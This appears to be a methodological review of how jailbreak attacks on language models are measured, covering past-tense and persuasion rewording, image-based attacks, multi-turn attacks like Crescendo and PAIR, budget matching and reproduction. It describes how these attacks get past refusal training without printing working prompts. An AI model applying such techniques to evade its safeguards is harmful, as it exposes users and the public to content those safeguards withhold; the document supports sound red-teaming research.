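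That 87-point gain combines the effects of the change of tense, the rewriter's other changes and the 20 tries. The paper doesn't report how many times each direct request was sent, but extra tries could only have raised the 1% rate for direct requests. Since GPT-4o complied with 57% of requests after a single past-tense try, rewriting raised compliance by at least about 56 points with one try each. Repetition is also unlikely to explain most of the 88%, since Hughes and colleagues' figures imply that sending GPT-4o each plain request 500 times succeeded for at most about 19% of another test set.

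To test whether the past tense itself mattered, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with the future tense, again with 20 tries. These are the GPT-4 judge's figures:

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past minus future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 16 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 48 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 49 points |
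| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 43 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 41 points |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 27 points |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 4 points |

On GPT-4o, the future tense gained 60 points and the past tense 87, so only 27 points depended on the past tense in particular. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the future tense gained only 5 points and the past tense 53. The attack therefore exploited a general weakness to rewording on GPT-4o and a much more specific one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

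The future tense isn't a neutral paraphrase, however. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat plans as more dangerous than history. Either would make the future-tense requests more likely to be refused and exaggerate the advantage of the past tense. Present-tense questions from the same rewriter would have been a better control. Readers also can't check the future-tense instructions, because the appendix prints the past-tense ones in their place, presumably by mistake.

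The margin between the past and future tense also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as judge, under instructions that require specific harmful details, the success rates on GPT-4o were 65% for the past tense and 47% for the future. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the future tense had the higher rate, 65% compared with 56%.

A developer needs to know whether a model is vulnerable to the past tense specifically or to rewording in general. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, the attack's success rate on other past-tense requests fell from 74% to 0%. The trained model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. They reported results only for direct and past-tense requests, so the training may have left the model just as vulnerable to other rewordings.

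### Persuasion and ordinary rewording

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared a wider range of rewordings. Vega and colleagues used this test set for random edits. The version here has 440 requests, all written as commands. GPT-4 rewrote every request in six writing styles and with five persuasion techniques, and Xie and colleagues tested the results on eight models. The table gives the base prompts' success rate on six of those models and the change in percentage points for five of the rewordings.

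| Model | Base prompt | Question | Slang | Technical terms | Role play | Logical appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +12 | +19 | +5 | +60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 | +3 | +15 | +4 | +52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +2 | +5 | +10 | −4 | +38 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 | −4 | +17 | 0 | +67 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −8 | −4 | +13 | +19 | +38 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −13 | −11 | +16 | +30 | +13 |

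The writing styles can serve as a paraphrase baseline for persuasion, since the same model wrote both. Technical terms are a demanding baseline because they helped the attack on every model. On GPT-4o, a logical appeal beat them by 41 points, so persuasion helped far more than rewording there. On Mistral 7B, the logical appeal did 3 points worse than technical terms, although Mistral already complies with 67% of base prompts, which leaves little room for improvement. Role play was the most effective writing style on Mistral but made the attack slightly less effective on Llama 3 8B.

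These figures also help interpret the past-tense experiment, in which the rewriter turned commands into questions as well as changing the tense. Phrasing a request as a question instead of a command raised success on GPT-4o by only 2 points, so the form of the sentence probably explains little of the 60-point gain from the future tense. The two studies used different requests and numbers of tries, so this is only indirect evidence.

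A rewording baseline can also help show whether training a specialized attacker was worthwhile. In *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), a language model trained to disguise harmful requests as stories succeeded on 81.0% of 200 requests to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. The paper reports this as a 54-fold improvement over direct requests, which succeeded on 1.5%. A model given only instructions to reframe the requests succeeded on 12.0%. The improvement over that baseline is about sevenfold, or 69 percentage points. Unless the same underlying model wrote both sets of stories, some of that difference could come from the choice of model instead of the training.

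Researchers can also paraphrase the attack itself to see whether its exact wording matters. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an attack that feeds false claims to AI agents that make purchases. The researchers wrote the key sentence in 16 ways, and the paraphrased attack still worked on most but not all models.

In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), paraphrasing instead made attacks less successful. The researchers replaced words in 1,440 known jailbreaks with synonyms until a defense no longer recognized them as similar to stored examples. The share that succeeded against the defended model fell from 4.9% to 1.4%. The researchers suggest that the substitutions damaged whatever had made the jailbreaks work. Paraphrases of an attack therefore need the same check as paraphrases of a plain request, since a failure may only mean that the paraphrase was badly written.

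### When rewriting softens the request

The most serious problem with rewording is that it can make the request milder. A request for a finished piece of harmful writing may become a question about how people produce such writing, which a model can answer in general terms. The model's compliance then isn't good evidence that the rewording got past its safety training, because the model answered an easier question.

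This drift can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose an attack gets answers that fulfill 45 of 100 base prompts. The target model also answers the paraphrases of 40 prompts, but 25 of those answers only satisfy a milder version of the request. If the judge scores each answer against the paraphrase, the attack seems to add 5 points. If the judge scores it against the base prompt, the baseline falls to 15% and the attack adds 30 points. An attack that softens its requests gets the same undeserved credit when the judge scores answers only against the wording the model received.

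This is another reason to score every answer against the base prompt, as MLCommons does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this, as did Xie and colleagues, but it didn't remove the problem entirely. According to the GPT-4 judge, the past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, but many of those answers were of little use to an attacker. Some, for example, gave generic advice on writing an article when the base prompt had asked for the article itself. Xie and colleagues similarly found that persuasion sometimes produced a bulleted list that looked like compliance but didn't fulfill the request. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues left out the results for one category of attack, content framing and deception, because of a limitation they found in the judge.

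A team can measure drift separately by sending the base prompts and the reworded ones to a model without safety training. If its answers fulfill the original request for 90 of 100 base prompts but for only 60 of the reworded ones, drift has reduced successes by a third. Refusals can't explain the drop, because this model doesn't refuse. The team can then repair the faulty versions before testing the target.

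### Removing one component at a time

Suppose an attack rewords the request and also gives the model a role to play. A team can test all four combinations on the same prompts, with the same number of tries. In this invented example, the success rates are:

| | No role | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 5% | 10% |
| Reworded | 25% | 60% |

Rewording alone adds 20 points and the role alone adds 5, but together they add 55. The extra 30 points are an interaction, meaning an effect that appears only when both components are present. For instance, the role may give the model a reason to answer that is convincing only when the request no longer sounds like a crime.

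How the 55 points divide between the two components depends on the order in which the team adds them to the plain prompt. If rewording comes first, it adds 20 points and the role adds 35. If the role comes first, it adds 5 and rewording adds 50. Averaging the two orders gives 35 points to rewording and 20 to the role, but that split is only a convention for sharing the credit.

Many papers only remove components from the full attack, a procedure called ablation. Here, removing the role lowers the success rate by 35 points and removing the rewording lowers it by 50. Those losses add up to 85 points, but the full attack gained only 55. A paper that tested only the separate components would have the opposite problem, because their gains add up to just 25 points. Reporting all four rates avoids both mistakes.

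The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Rewording multiplies the odds of success by about 6.3, and the role by about 2.1. If the two effects multiplied, the combined attack would succeed on about 41% of prompts. It actually succeeds on 60%, which leaves 19 points unexplained instead of 30.

Five components give 32 combinations, and testing them all may be impractical. A team can instead run 12 versions: the plain prompt, the full attack, each component by itself, and the full attack with each component removed in turn. The results would show that components interact, but often not which ones. The same approach works for attacks that span several messages, where each component may be a separate turn.

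### Replace the component instead of deleting it

Deleting a component also shortens the prompt and may change its structure, so it is usually better to replace the component with something harmless of the same kind. The choice between deleting and replacing reverses the conclusion in *PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested harmful requests on two open models with no earlier conversation, with an invented harmless conversation and with an invented malicious one.

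| Model | No conversation | Harmless conversation | Malicious conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 45.00% | 21.25% | 38.75% |
| Vicuna | 36.50% | 18.50% | 31.50% |

On LLaVA, the malicious conversation lowers success by 6.25 points compared with no conversation and raises it by 17.5 points compared with a harmless one. An attacker deciding whether to use a fake conversation needs the first comparison, which shows that asking directly works better. A researcher testing whether malicious content in the conversation weakens refusals needs the second, because the harmless conversation controls for the effect of having any conversation.

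Attacks that use images need a similar control. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) optimized images to make Meta's Chameleon model comply with harmful requests. About 70% of the requests succeeded with an optimized image, compared with 2.5% without an attack. Their main comparisons don't include an ordinary image, so they can't separate the effect of optimizing the image from the effect of adding one. The unoptimized image that each search started from would have been a natural placebo.

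In the full version of the attack, the search looked for an image that made the model begin its answer with an agreeable opening tied to the specific request. Removing that tie, so that the search aimed only for a generic agreeable word, lowered the success rate to between 14% and 19%. The images were otherwise made in the same way, so this is strong evidence that the choice of goal mattered.

### A controlled study of jailbreak images

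In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (October 2026), Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tried to separate the components of image attacks more thoroughly. Researchers had proposed conflicting explanations for why such attacks work, including the visual complexity of the images and how closely they relate to the request. Chen and colleagues ran four known families of attack on five models using the 313 prompts from Souly and colleagues, keeping the harmful instruction identical across conditions and using a language model as judge.

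The first experiment included a placebo control. One arm received the harmful request as text, another received the same text with an unrelated harmless photograph, and a third received an attack image. CS-DJ, the attack in the table below, breaks the request into three pieces of text and places them in a grid with nine other pictures.

| Model | Text only | Text and harmless image | Attack image |
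|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 60% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 84% |

The test with a harmless image rules out the possibility that any picture would weaken refusals, since only GLM complied more often with one, by about 2 points. But besides adding a suspicious picture, the attack moves the request from the text into the image, breaks it up and adds a harmless-looking message. The 28 points on GPT-4o measure the combined effect of all these changes.

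### Experiments that changed too much

Chen and colleagues then varied the images to find out which property mattered. Their early results couldn't separate the effect of visual complexity from that of whether the model could see the harmful request. On Gemma, success rose from 16.0% with one tile to 19.5% with four and 61.7% with twelve, but the tiles containing the harmful text came last in the set, so they appeared only in the twelve-tile version. A second version of the experiment kept the size of the whole image constant but had the same flaw.

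In a corrected test, every image had twelve tiles, three of them with text, and only the number of different pictures in the other nine varied. The success rate on Gemma was 46.0% with one picture, 46.0% with three and 45.4% with nine. On Qwen it rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, which could easily be chance. The test found no detectable effect of visual variety, but it can't show whether the number of tiles matters, because that never changed.

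How the pictures were fitted into the image mattered more, though nobody had meant to test it. The original attack placed its pictures on white backgrounds, while the team's version stretched them into squares. On Gemma, the white-background version succeeded on 60% of prompts and the square one on 41%. Much of this 19-point gap is associated with the amount of white in the image, but the two versions also resized the pictures differently, so the cause is uncertain. Anyone who reimplements an attack before removing a component could introduce a gap of this size without noticing, so it makes sense to compare the reimplementation with the original first.

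On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a filter made the choice of images appear to have a large effect. Success was 0% when the nine pictures were random noise and 32% when they were ordinary photographs. In the logs, all 313 noise requests had received an empty reply or an error from the provider, so the model never answered any of them. OpenAI's filters also affected the comparison in the past-tense study, where they blocked 78% of direct requests to the o1 models but only 27% of past-tense ones. Both differences in success rates reflect the whole service and can't be credited to the model's refusal training.

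The image study also includes a two-by-two experiment. The attack draws the harmful request as text in an image, and Chen and colleagues varied the size of that text and whether blank colored panels surrounded it.

| Model and text size | No panels | Panels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, full size | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemma, quarter size | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| GLM, full size | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| GLM, quarter size | 50.2% | 80.8% |

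On Gemma, the panels add 10 to 13 points whether the text is full-size or small, so there is little sign that panels and text size interact. On GLM, the panels add about 3 points to full-size text and 31 to small text. A researcher who tested GLM only at full size would conclude that the panels hardly matter. These rates come from one response per prompt, so they are less certain than they look. When the team collected three responses per prompt on Gemma, the apparent 7-point gain from shrinking text without panels fell to about 1 point.

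### Crediting a single property

Chen and colleagues attributed a difference in success to a property only if no other measured property changed. They measured several properties of each image, including its level of detail, compressed file size, number of tiles, similarity to the request and whether its pictures were photographs or computer-generated. When two or more changed together, they attributed the result to the combination. Five of the 13 main tests remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but only one of those five isolated a single measured property.

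In that test, the team first paired each harmful request with computer-generated scenes made to match it, then shuffled the scenes so that every request got those made for another. Both arms used the same scenes overall, so the average detail, file size and number of tiles stayed practically the same, and only the match between scene and request changed. On Qwen, the shuffle lowered success by 11.9 points.

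Most of the shuffled scenes came from a different category of harm, which might itself have affected the model. When the team shuffled scenes only within categories, success still fell by 8.9 points. When a judge from outside OpenAI scored the original shuffle, success also fell, by 20.8 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. None of the other four models showed a significant effect. On a second test set with 119 usable prompts, Qwen's success rate fell by 6 points, too small a drop to detect reliably with so few prompts.

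Even this result has two possible explanations. Matching scenes may make the model more likely to comply, or unrelated harmful scenes may make it more likely to refuse. Either would explain why Qwen refused more often after the shuffle. Chen and colleagues propose testing harmless, unrelated scenes from the same image generator but haven't yet run this control. If the attack worked as well with the harmless scenes as with the matching ones, the shuffled scenes must have made the model more likely to refuse.

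The rule is a good minimum standard, but it covers only the properties the researchers thought to measure, which did not include the white backgrounds. They also chose the rule after collecting the data, which they acknowledge makes independent replication more important. And they make one exception that is hard to defend, which is that they don't count a property as a possible explanation if it moves in the opposite direction to the success rate. In one experiment, for example, file size fell as success rose, but smaller files could themselves make an attack more effective.

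For text attacks, the list of measured properties might include length, language, tone, sentence form, the amount of specific detail and any stated purpose. A team should write the list before testing and report every item that differs between the arms. The shuffle also works for text. If an attack uses a persuasive argument written for each request, the team can attach each argument to a different request. The length, style and persuasive language stay the same on average, and only the argument's relevance changes. If the shuffled arguments work just as well, the model is responding to persuasive language whether or not the argument fits the request.

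## Compare with earlier attacks on equal terms

If a new attack succeeds on more prompts than the best earlier ones under the same conditions, it has added to what attackers could already do. Comparing it only with plain requests, random edits and paraphrases can't establish this, because an attack could beat all of them and still be weaker than an existing one.

Comparing attacks only with each other can't show whether any of them works better than a plain request. When Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Vicuna 7B, an older open model, plain requests sent once succeeded 24% of the time. An attack that translates each request into four less common languages, and so gets four responses, succeeded only 6% of the time with the same judge. A ranking of the eight attacks would put translation last but wouldn't show that it did worse than plain requests.

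Showing that a new attack beats an older one doesn't show that it beats persistent plain requests today, even if the older attack beat plain requests in its original paper. That paper may have sent each request only once, to a model that few people still use.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on the budget. In the same tests on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 32% for DeepInception, the layered-fiction attack. But the rewriting attack could draw 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%, which was worse than sending a single plain request. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so part of its fall may come from having fewer starting points. The team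 used only 50 requests and didn't repeat the runs, but the gap between the two attacks shifted by 82 points, which is too large to dismiss as chance.

### Eleven attacks with the same limit

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied one limit to a larger group of 11 attacks, none of which needs access to a model's internals. Three use fixed templates written by people, seven use a second language model to write or improve prompts, and one, Best-of-N, resamples random edits. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models.

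Each attack could get up to 100 responses from the target per request. Refusals, blocked requests and responses from an attack's warm-up phase all counted toward this limit. An attack stopped at its first success on a request, and the team plotted the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded at every limit from 1 to 100. The template attacks have only five or eight templates each, so the team reported a single success rate for each instead of a curve.

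TAP is an attack that grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak branches. On Llama 3.1 8B, with five calls per request, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 91.5% and Best-of-N on 96.0%. The gap at 100 calls is only nine of 200 requests, so it is safer to conclude that TAP lost its advantage than that Best-of-N is better.

The order also changed on a second test set of 100 requests. These are average success rates across the five models for five of the attacks:

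| Calls allowed per request | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

Among the eight attacks that could use the full budget, PAIR ranked last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Its developers could truthfully present it as strong or weak by choosing the call limit. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and embeds it in another task, ranked first at every limit.

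On the first test set, Best-of-N averaged 81.3% with 100 calls, more than every attack driven by a language model except ReNeLLM, which averaged 98.7%. Another table in the same paper gives Best-of-N 78.4% under what should have been the same settings. The lower figure wouldn't change its rank, but the difference is a reason not to give much weight to gaps of a few points. The team's confidence intervals come from resampling the requests, so they don't cover variation between runs.

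The average also hides large differences between models. On GPT-4o, Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of requests, compared with 85.0% for TAP and 78.5% for PAIR. On the larger gpt-oss model, Best-of-N reached 71.0%, while TAP reached only 22.5% and PAIR 30.5%. A new attack could look like a large improvement or a step backward, depending on which earlier attack its developers compared it with and which model they tested.

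Random edits may not do as well against newer models. To test an attack of their own, He and colleagues ran several of the earlier attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 calls per request and a different judge. Best-of-N averaged 7.0%, compared with 35.0% for TAP and 35.3% for ReNeLLM. The lower call limit probably explains some of this, since Best-of-N improves slowly, and the different judge may explain some too.

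The main comparison has no arm with unmodified prompts, so it can't show how much any of the 11 attacks improves on sending the plain request. Adding that arm would have taken only 1,000 responses, one from each of the five models for each of the 200 requests. One response per request would have been enough because the targets ran at temperature 0, where repeating a plain request gives nearly the same answer each time.

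### Rivals with badly chosen settings

Even with the same number of responses, an earlier attack can look weak because the researchers chose poor settings for it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* measures this effect with union coverage and the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM), the gap between the best and average success rates divided by the best.

One of its two case studies is PAIR, whose developers supply three sets of instructions for the model that rewrites the prompts. Each set tells it to use a different kind of persuasion. The paper tried each set with one, two and three rounds of rewriting, for nine configurations in all. On Mistral 7B, with 100 prompts, the success rates were:

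| Instructions | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| Average of the three | 20% | 40% | 59% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best configuration reached 69% and all nine averaged 39.7%, which gives a VSM of 0.425. On a second model, Qwen3 0.6B, the best reached 75%, the average was 51.6% and the VSM was 0.312.

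Most of this sensitivity comes from the number of rounds, which a fair comparison would match anyway. Among the three-round configurations on Mistral, the average success rate is 59% and the VSM falls to about 0.14. The success rate still varies between 53% and 69% depending on the choice of instructions. A new attack that succeeded on 60% of prompts would beat PAIR run with either of the two weaker sets of instructions, but lose to PAIR run with the strongest.

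The union coverage of 88% also needs careful interpretation, because running all three sets takes three times as many responses as running one. With one round, the three sets succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of prompts, and at least one set succeeded on 48%. If the sets had succeeded independently of one another, the expected figure would be 49%. The sets may suit different prompts, as the paper concludes, or each attempt may depend heavily on luck. Running the strongest set three times would help distinguish these explanations.

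The other case study is an attack that teaches the model a code through examples and then makes the request in that code. The paper tested 36 combinations of the attack's two main settings. On Mistral 7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of prompts and the average one on 16%, so a researcher who picked a combination at random would report about a fifth of the best success rate, on average. But the average depends on which combinations the researcher includes. Many of these 36 almost never worked, and an attacker would abandon them after a few tries.

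A full search takes 36 responses for each of 100 prompts, or 3,600 per model. The position paper points out that researchers who choose a setting by experiment have already run much of this search and only need to report the results. It also acknowledges that nobody can try every setting of an attack like PAIR, and its experiments left out commercial models because of the expense.

Tuning on a small separate set of prompts requires far fewer responses. Trying 36 combinations on 15 spare prompts takes 540 responses, and testing the best one on the 100 test prompts takes another 100, or 640 in total. A score from 15 prompts is rough, because a combination that works half the time could easily score 40% or 60%. A team could therefore retest the best four or five combinations on more spare prompts.

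If the developers of a new attack tried 30 versions before settling on one, they should also give each rival attack a search of similar size. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues avoided some of the bias from unequal tuning by listing the documented options for every attack and choosing those with the highest success rates across their models. They also excluded any model that had helped create or tune the attacks, because the attacks might work unusually well on it.

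### Conversations and single prompts

A multi-turn attack spreads a harmful request over a conversation, often starting with innocent questions. Papers often count the whole conversation as one attempt. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this when it compares single prompts with conversations of two to six turns. But the two aren't equal for the attacker, who gets five responses from a five-turn conversation and only one from a single prompt. An attacker who writes each message after reading the last reply also gets feedback. The target's earlier answers also stay in its context, which may make the next step seem natural.

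*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports a success rate of 86% with up to five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from the target's replies. But if a single-turn attempt works 35% of the time on every prompt, five separate attempts would succeed at least once on about 88% of prompts. Prompts differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower. Without an arm that makes five single-turn attempts per prompt, the 51-point difference can't show that conversation helps.

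Two additional arms would help separate the advantages of extra tries, feedback and a shared conversation. In an invented example, one attempt succeeds on 35% of prompts. Five attempts in separate chats, written without looking at the replies, succeed on 60%. Five attempts in separate chats, each revised after the last refusal, succeed on 72%, and a full five-turn conversation succeeds on 86%. Extra tries account for 25 percentage points, feedback for 12 and the shared conversation for 14.

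*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an equal comparison. It limited conversations to five turns and adjusted the single-turn attacks to make roughly as many calls to the target model. Some single-turn attacks could still be adjusted after refusals, but the target never saw the earlier exchanges. The table shows the best of three single-turn attacks and the best of four multi-turn attacks that needed no special training, with results averaged over three test sets.

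| Target model | Best single-turn attack | Best multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 35% |

Multi-turn attacks had no general advantage here. The best single-turn attack averaged 40.9% across the three models, and the best multi-turn attack averaged 38.4%. On gpt-oss-20b, however, multi-turn attacks often worked, while single-turn attacks almost never did.

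The attacks also used different helper models. The multi-turn attacks used GPT-4o to plan or write their messages, while at least two of the single-turn attacks used a 7-billion-parameter model. The stronger helper should give the multi-turn attacks an advantage, so it can't explain why they did worse on Qwen and Llama, but it could explain part of their lead on gpt-oss-20b.

Two other multi-turn attacks in the study used models trained specifically for such conversations, and they averaged 65% and 70%. A trained single-turn attacker averaged 26%, so training alone doesn't guarantee a high score. A count of target calls also leaves out the resources used for training.

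### Taking multi-turn attacks apart

Multi-turn attacks can also differ in how often they retry, when they start over and which judge decides whether they succeeded. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2026) rebuilds five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts so that researchers can change one part at a time. One part writes the prompts, another revises prompts that failed, and a control policy decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. *MT-JailBench* sets the budget and the judge separately.

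They ran each attack on 159 requests with two budgets. The generous one followed the attack's original paper and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited one allowed 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. They also scored the results in two ways, using either the attack's own judge or a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. These are the results on GPT-4o:

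| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

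Under the conditions closest to the original papers, Chain of Attack ranks first and Crescendo fourth. With the limited budget and three judges, Crescendo ranks first. Under the stricter rule, changing only the budget reverses the order of the top two. X-Teaming leads Crescendo by about 8 points with the generous budget and trails it by about 8 with the limited one.

ActorBreaker loses more than half its successes under the limit, probably because it relies on abandoning a failed storyline and starting another. Foot-In-The-Door hardly depends on the budget, but most of its successes disappear when three judges must agree. Crescendo gains 5 points with fewer exchanges, but this is a difference of about eight requests and may be due to chance or the different retry rules.

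No attack is best everywhere. On GPT-5, with the limited budget and three judges, X-Teaming beat Crescendo by 25.2% to 18.3%.

To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks. Replacing the part that writes the prompts lowered success substantially, while changing the revision method or control policy had moderate effects. The two attacks with the best prompt writers, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after receiving the target's last reply. The other three plan their messages in advance, so much of the apparent difference in writing quality may come from feedback.

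The swaps don't fully separate the effects of the parts, because the team kept the best version after each stage and built the next stage on it. A control policy that adds little to Crescendo might add more to an attack that often needs correcting. Still, an attack combining Crescendo's prompt writer with X-Teaming's revision method and control policy beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models, as one would expect if the team had identified the stronger parts correctly.

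Another experiment tested whether an attack needs different strategies. X-Teaming plans a new strategy for each run, while Crescendo reuses one strategy and relies on randomness to vary the conversation. When both used the same revision method and control policy, Crescendo's prompt writer reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming's took more runs to match it. A paper that credits its results to varied strategies should therefore include an arm that repeats a single strategy the same number of times.

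### Units of budget

Every attack needs target calls, and their number matters to a real attacker because providers limit how fast people can send requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. But two attacks that make the same number of target calls can differ greatly in the other resources they use.

| Unit | What it misses | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Helper models, human design work, length of prompts and answers | Hosted models that limit or monitor use |
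| Attacker calls (responses from a helper model that writes prompts) | Exposure to the target's provider, quality of the helper | Attackers who pay for a helper model |
| Computation | Risk of detection, human work | Models the attacker has downloaded |
| Money | Skill, time, risk of detection | Comparing how expensive different models are to break |

The unit of measurement can change which attack looks more efficient. *Fair ASR* reports how many calls each attack needed to succeed on 60% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. ReNeLLM needed one target call per request but an average of 17.5 attacker calls, because it may rewrite a prompt many times before sending it. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM is better for someone who wants few target calls for fear of losing an account, and PAIR is better for someone whose main expense is the attacker model.

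The value of an attacker call also depends on the helper model. When the team replaced the helper model with another of about the same size, the average success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts over generations, rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. A comparison should therefore give every attack the same helper or report results with several helpers. The team's count leaves out calls to models that filter prompts or judge answers during the search.

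Hand-written templates look the most efficient by these measures. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates that disguise requests as programming tasks, averaged a 90.7% success rate with at most eight target calls and no attacker calls. Call counts leave out the work of designing the templates, but that is reasonable when measuring what an attacker can do today, because anyone can reuse the templates without repeating that work.

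Counting computation puts the target and every helper on one scale, which let Beyer and colleagues trade search steps against extra samples. It works less well for commercial models, because outsiders can't measure how much computation an answer takes. It also treats a call to the target and a call to a private helper as equivalent if they use the same amount of computation, although only the call to the target can get an account suspended.

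Money is the easiest unit for outsiders to understand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models by how much an attacker would spend to find a "universal jailbreak". This is defined as a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cyberattacks. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software that recombined them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. They then calculated the cost for an attacker who already had the same software.

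The estimated cost of an attack on Grok 4.5 was $58 for one that worked in every area tested and $24 for one that worked only in the cyber area. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. No universal jailbreak was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and finding one this way was estimated to cost more than $14,000.

Those figures are good for ranking the four models against the same attacker. The $14,000 is a lower limit because nobody found an attack. The estimates also assume an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI says that on some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

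A cost in dollars, like a figure in the other units, doesn't by itself show how much the attacks contribute. The announcement gives no cost for plain requests, so readers can't tell how much of Grok's weakness a patient user could exploit without the software. Prices also vary between providers and over time. If two models each take 5,000 calls to break and one charges ten times as much per call, the expensive one will appear up to ten times as secure. A paper that reports cost in dollars should therefore also report the number of calls.

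Comparing a reusable attack with one that searches again for every request also requires stating the number of requests, because the cost of discovering the reusable attack is spread over all of them. For example, an attack that costs $50 to develop and one cent per request is more expensive in total than one that costs $1 per request until the attacker has made about 50 requests, and cheaper after that.

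### Numbers copied from other papers

Copying an earlier attack's success rate from its original paper saves the work of rerunning the attack, but the copied rate is an external control. The judge, model version, test prompts and budget behind it may all differ from those in the new experiment.

Two sets of results for PAIR show how large the effect can be. Both come from He and colleagues, and both used the same helper model and the same target, Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0. On requests from HarmBench, *Fair ASR* reports a success rate of 79.5% with up to 100 calls, while *Not All Turns Matter* reports 35.2% with up to five. A new attack that succeeded on 50% of requests would therefore look better or worse than PAIR depending on which figure it was compared with. The difference in call limits explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. On JailbreakBench, another test set, PAIR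 had passed 30% by its third call in *Fair ASR* but reached only 20% with up to five calls in *Not All Turns Matter*. The two studies also used different judges and different selections of requests.

Even careful attempts to match an attack's original conditions can produce a different success rate. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to turn 30 papers into working attacks and ran each with the original test set, target model and settings, and with the same judge where possible. Their success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points.

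The near-zero average is slightly flattering. If an attack scored more than 10 points below the published figure, the system tried to repair the code and kept the new version unless it did worse. It did not do this when an attack scored too high. This is a reasonable way to find coding mistakes, but it raises the average.

If gaps of 5 or 6 points are common when researchers try to reproduce the original conditions, a 5-point lead over a number copied from the original paper is very weak evidence of progress. Maple and colleagues report that they couldn't reproduce some published success rates at all. They note that several of their attacks are years old and that the models in the original papers may have been easier to break.

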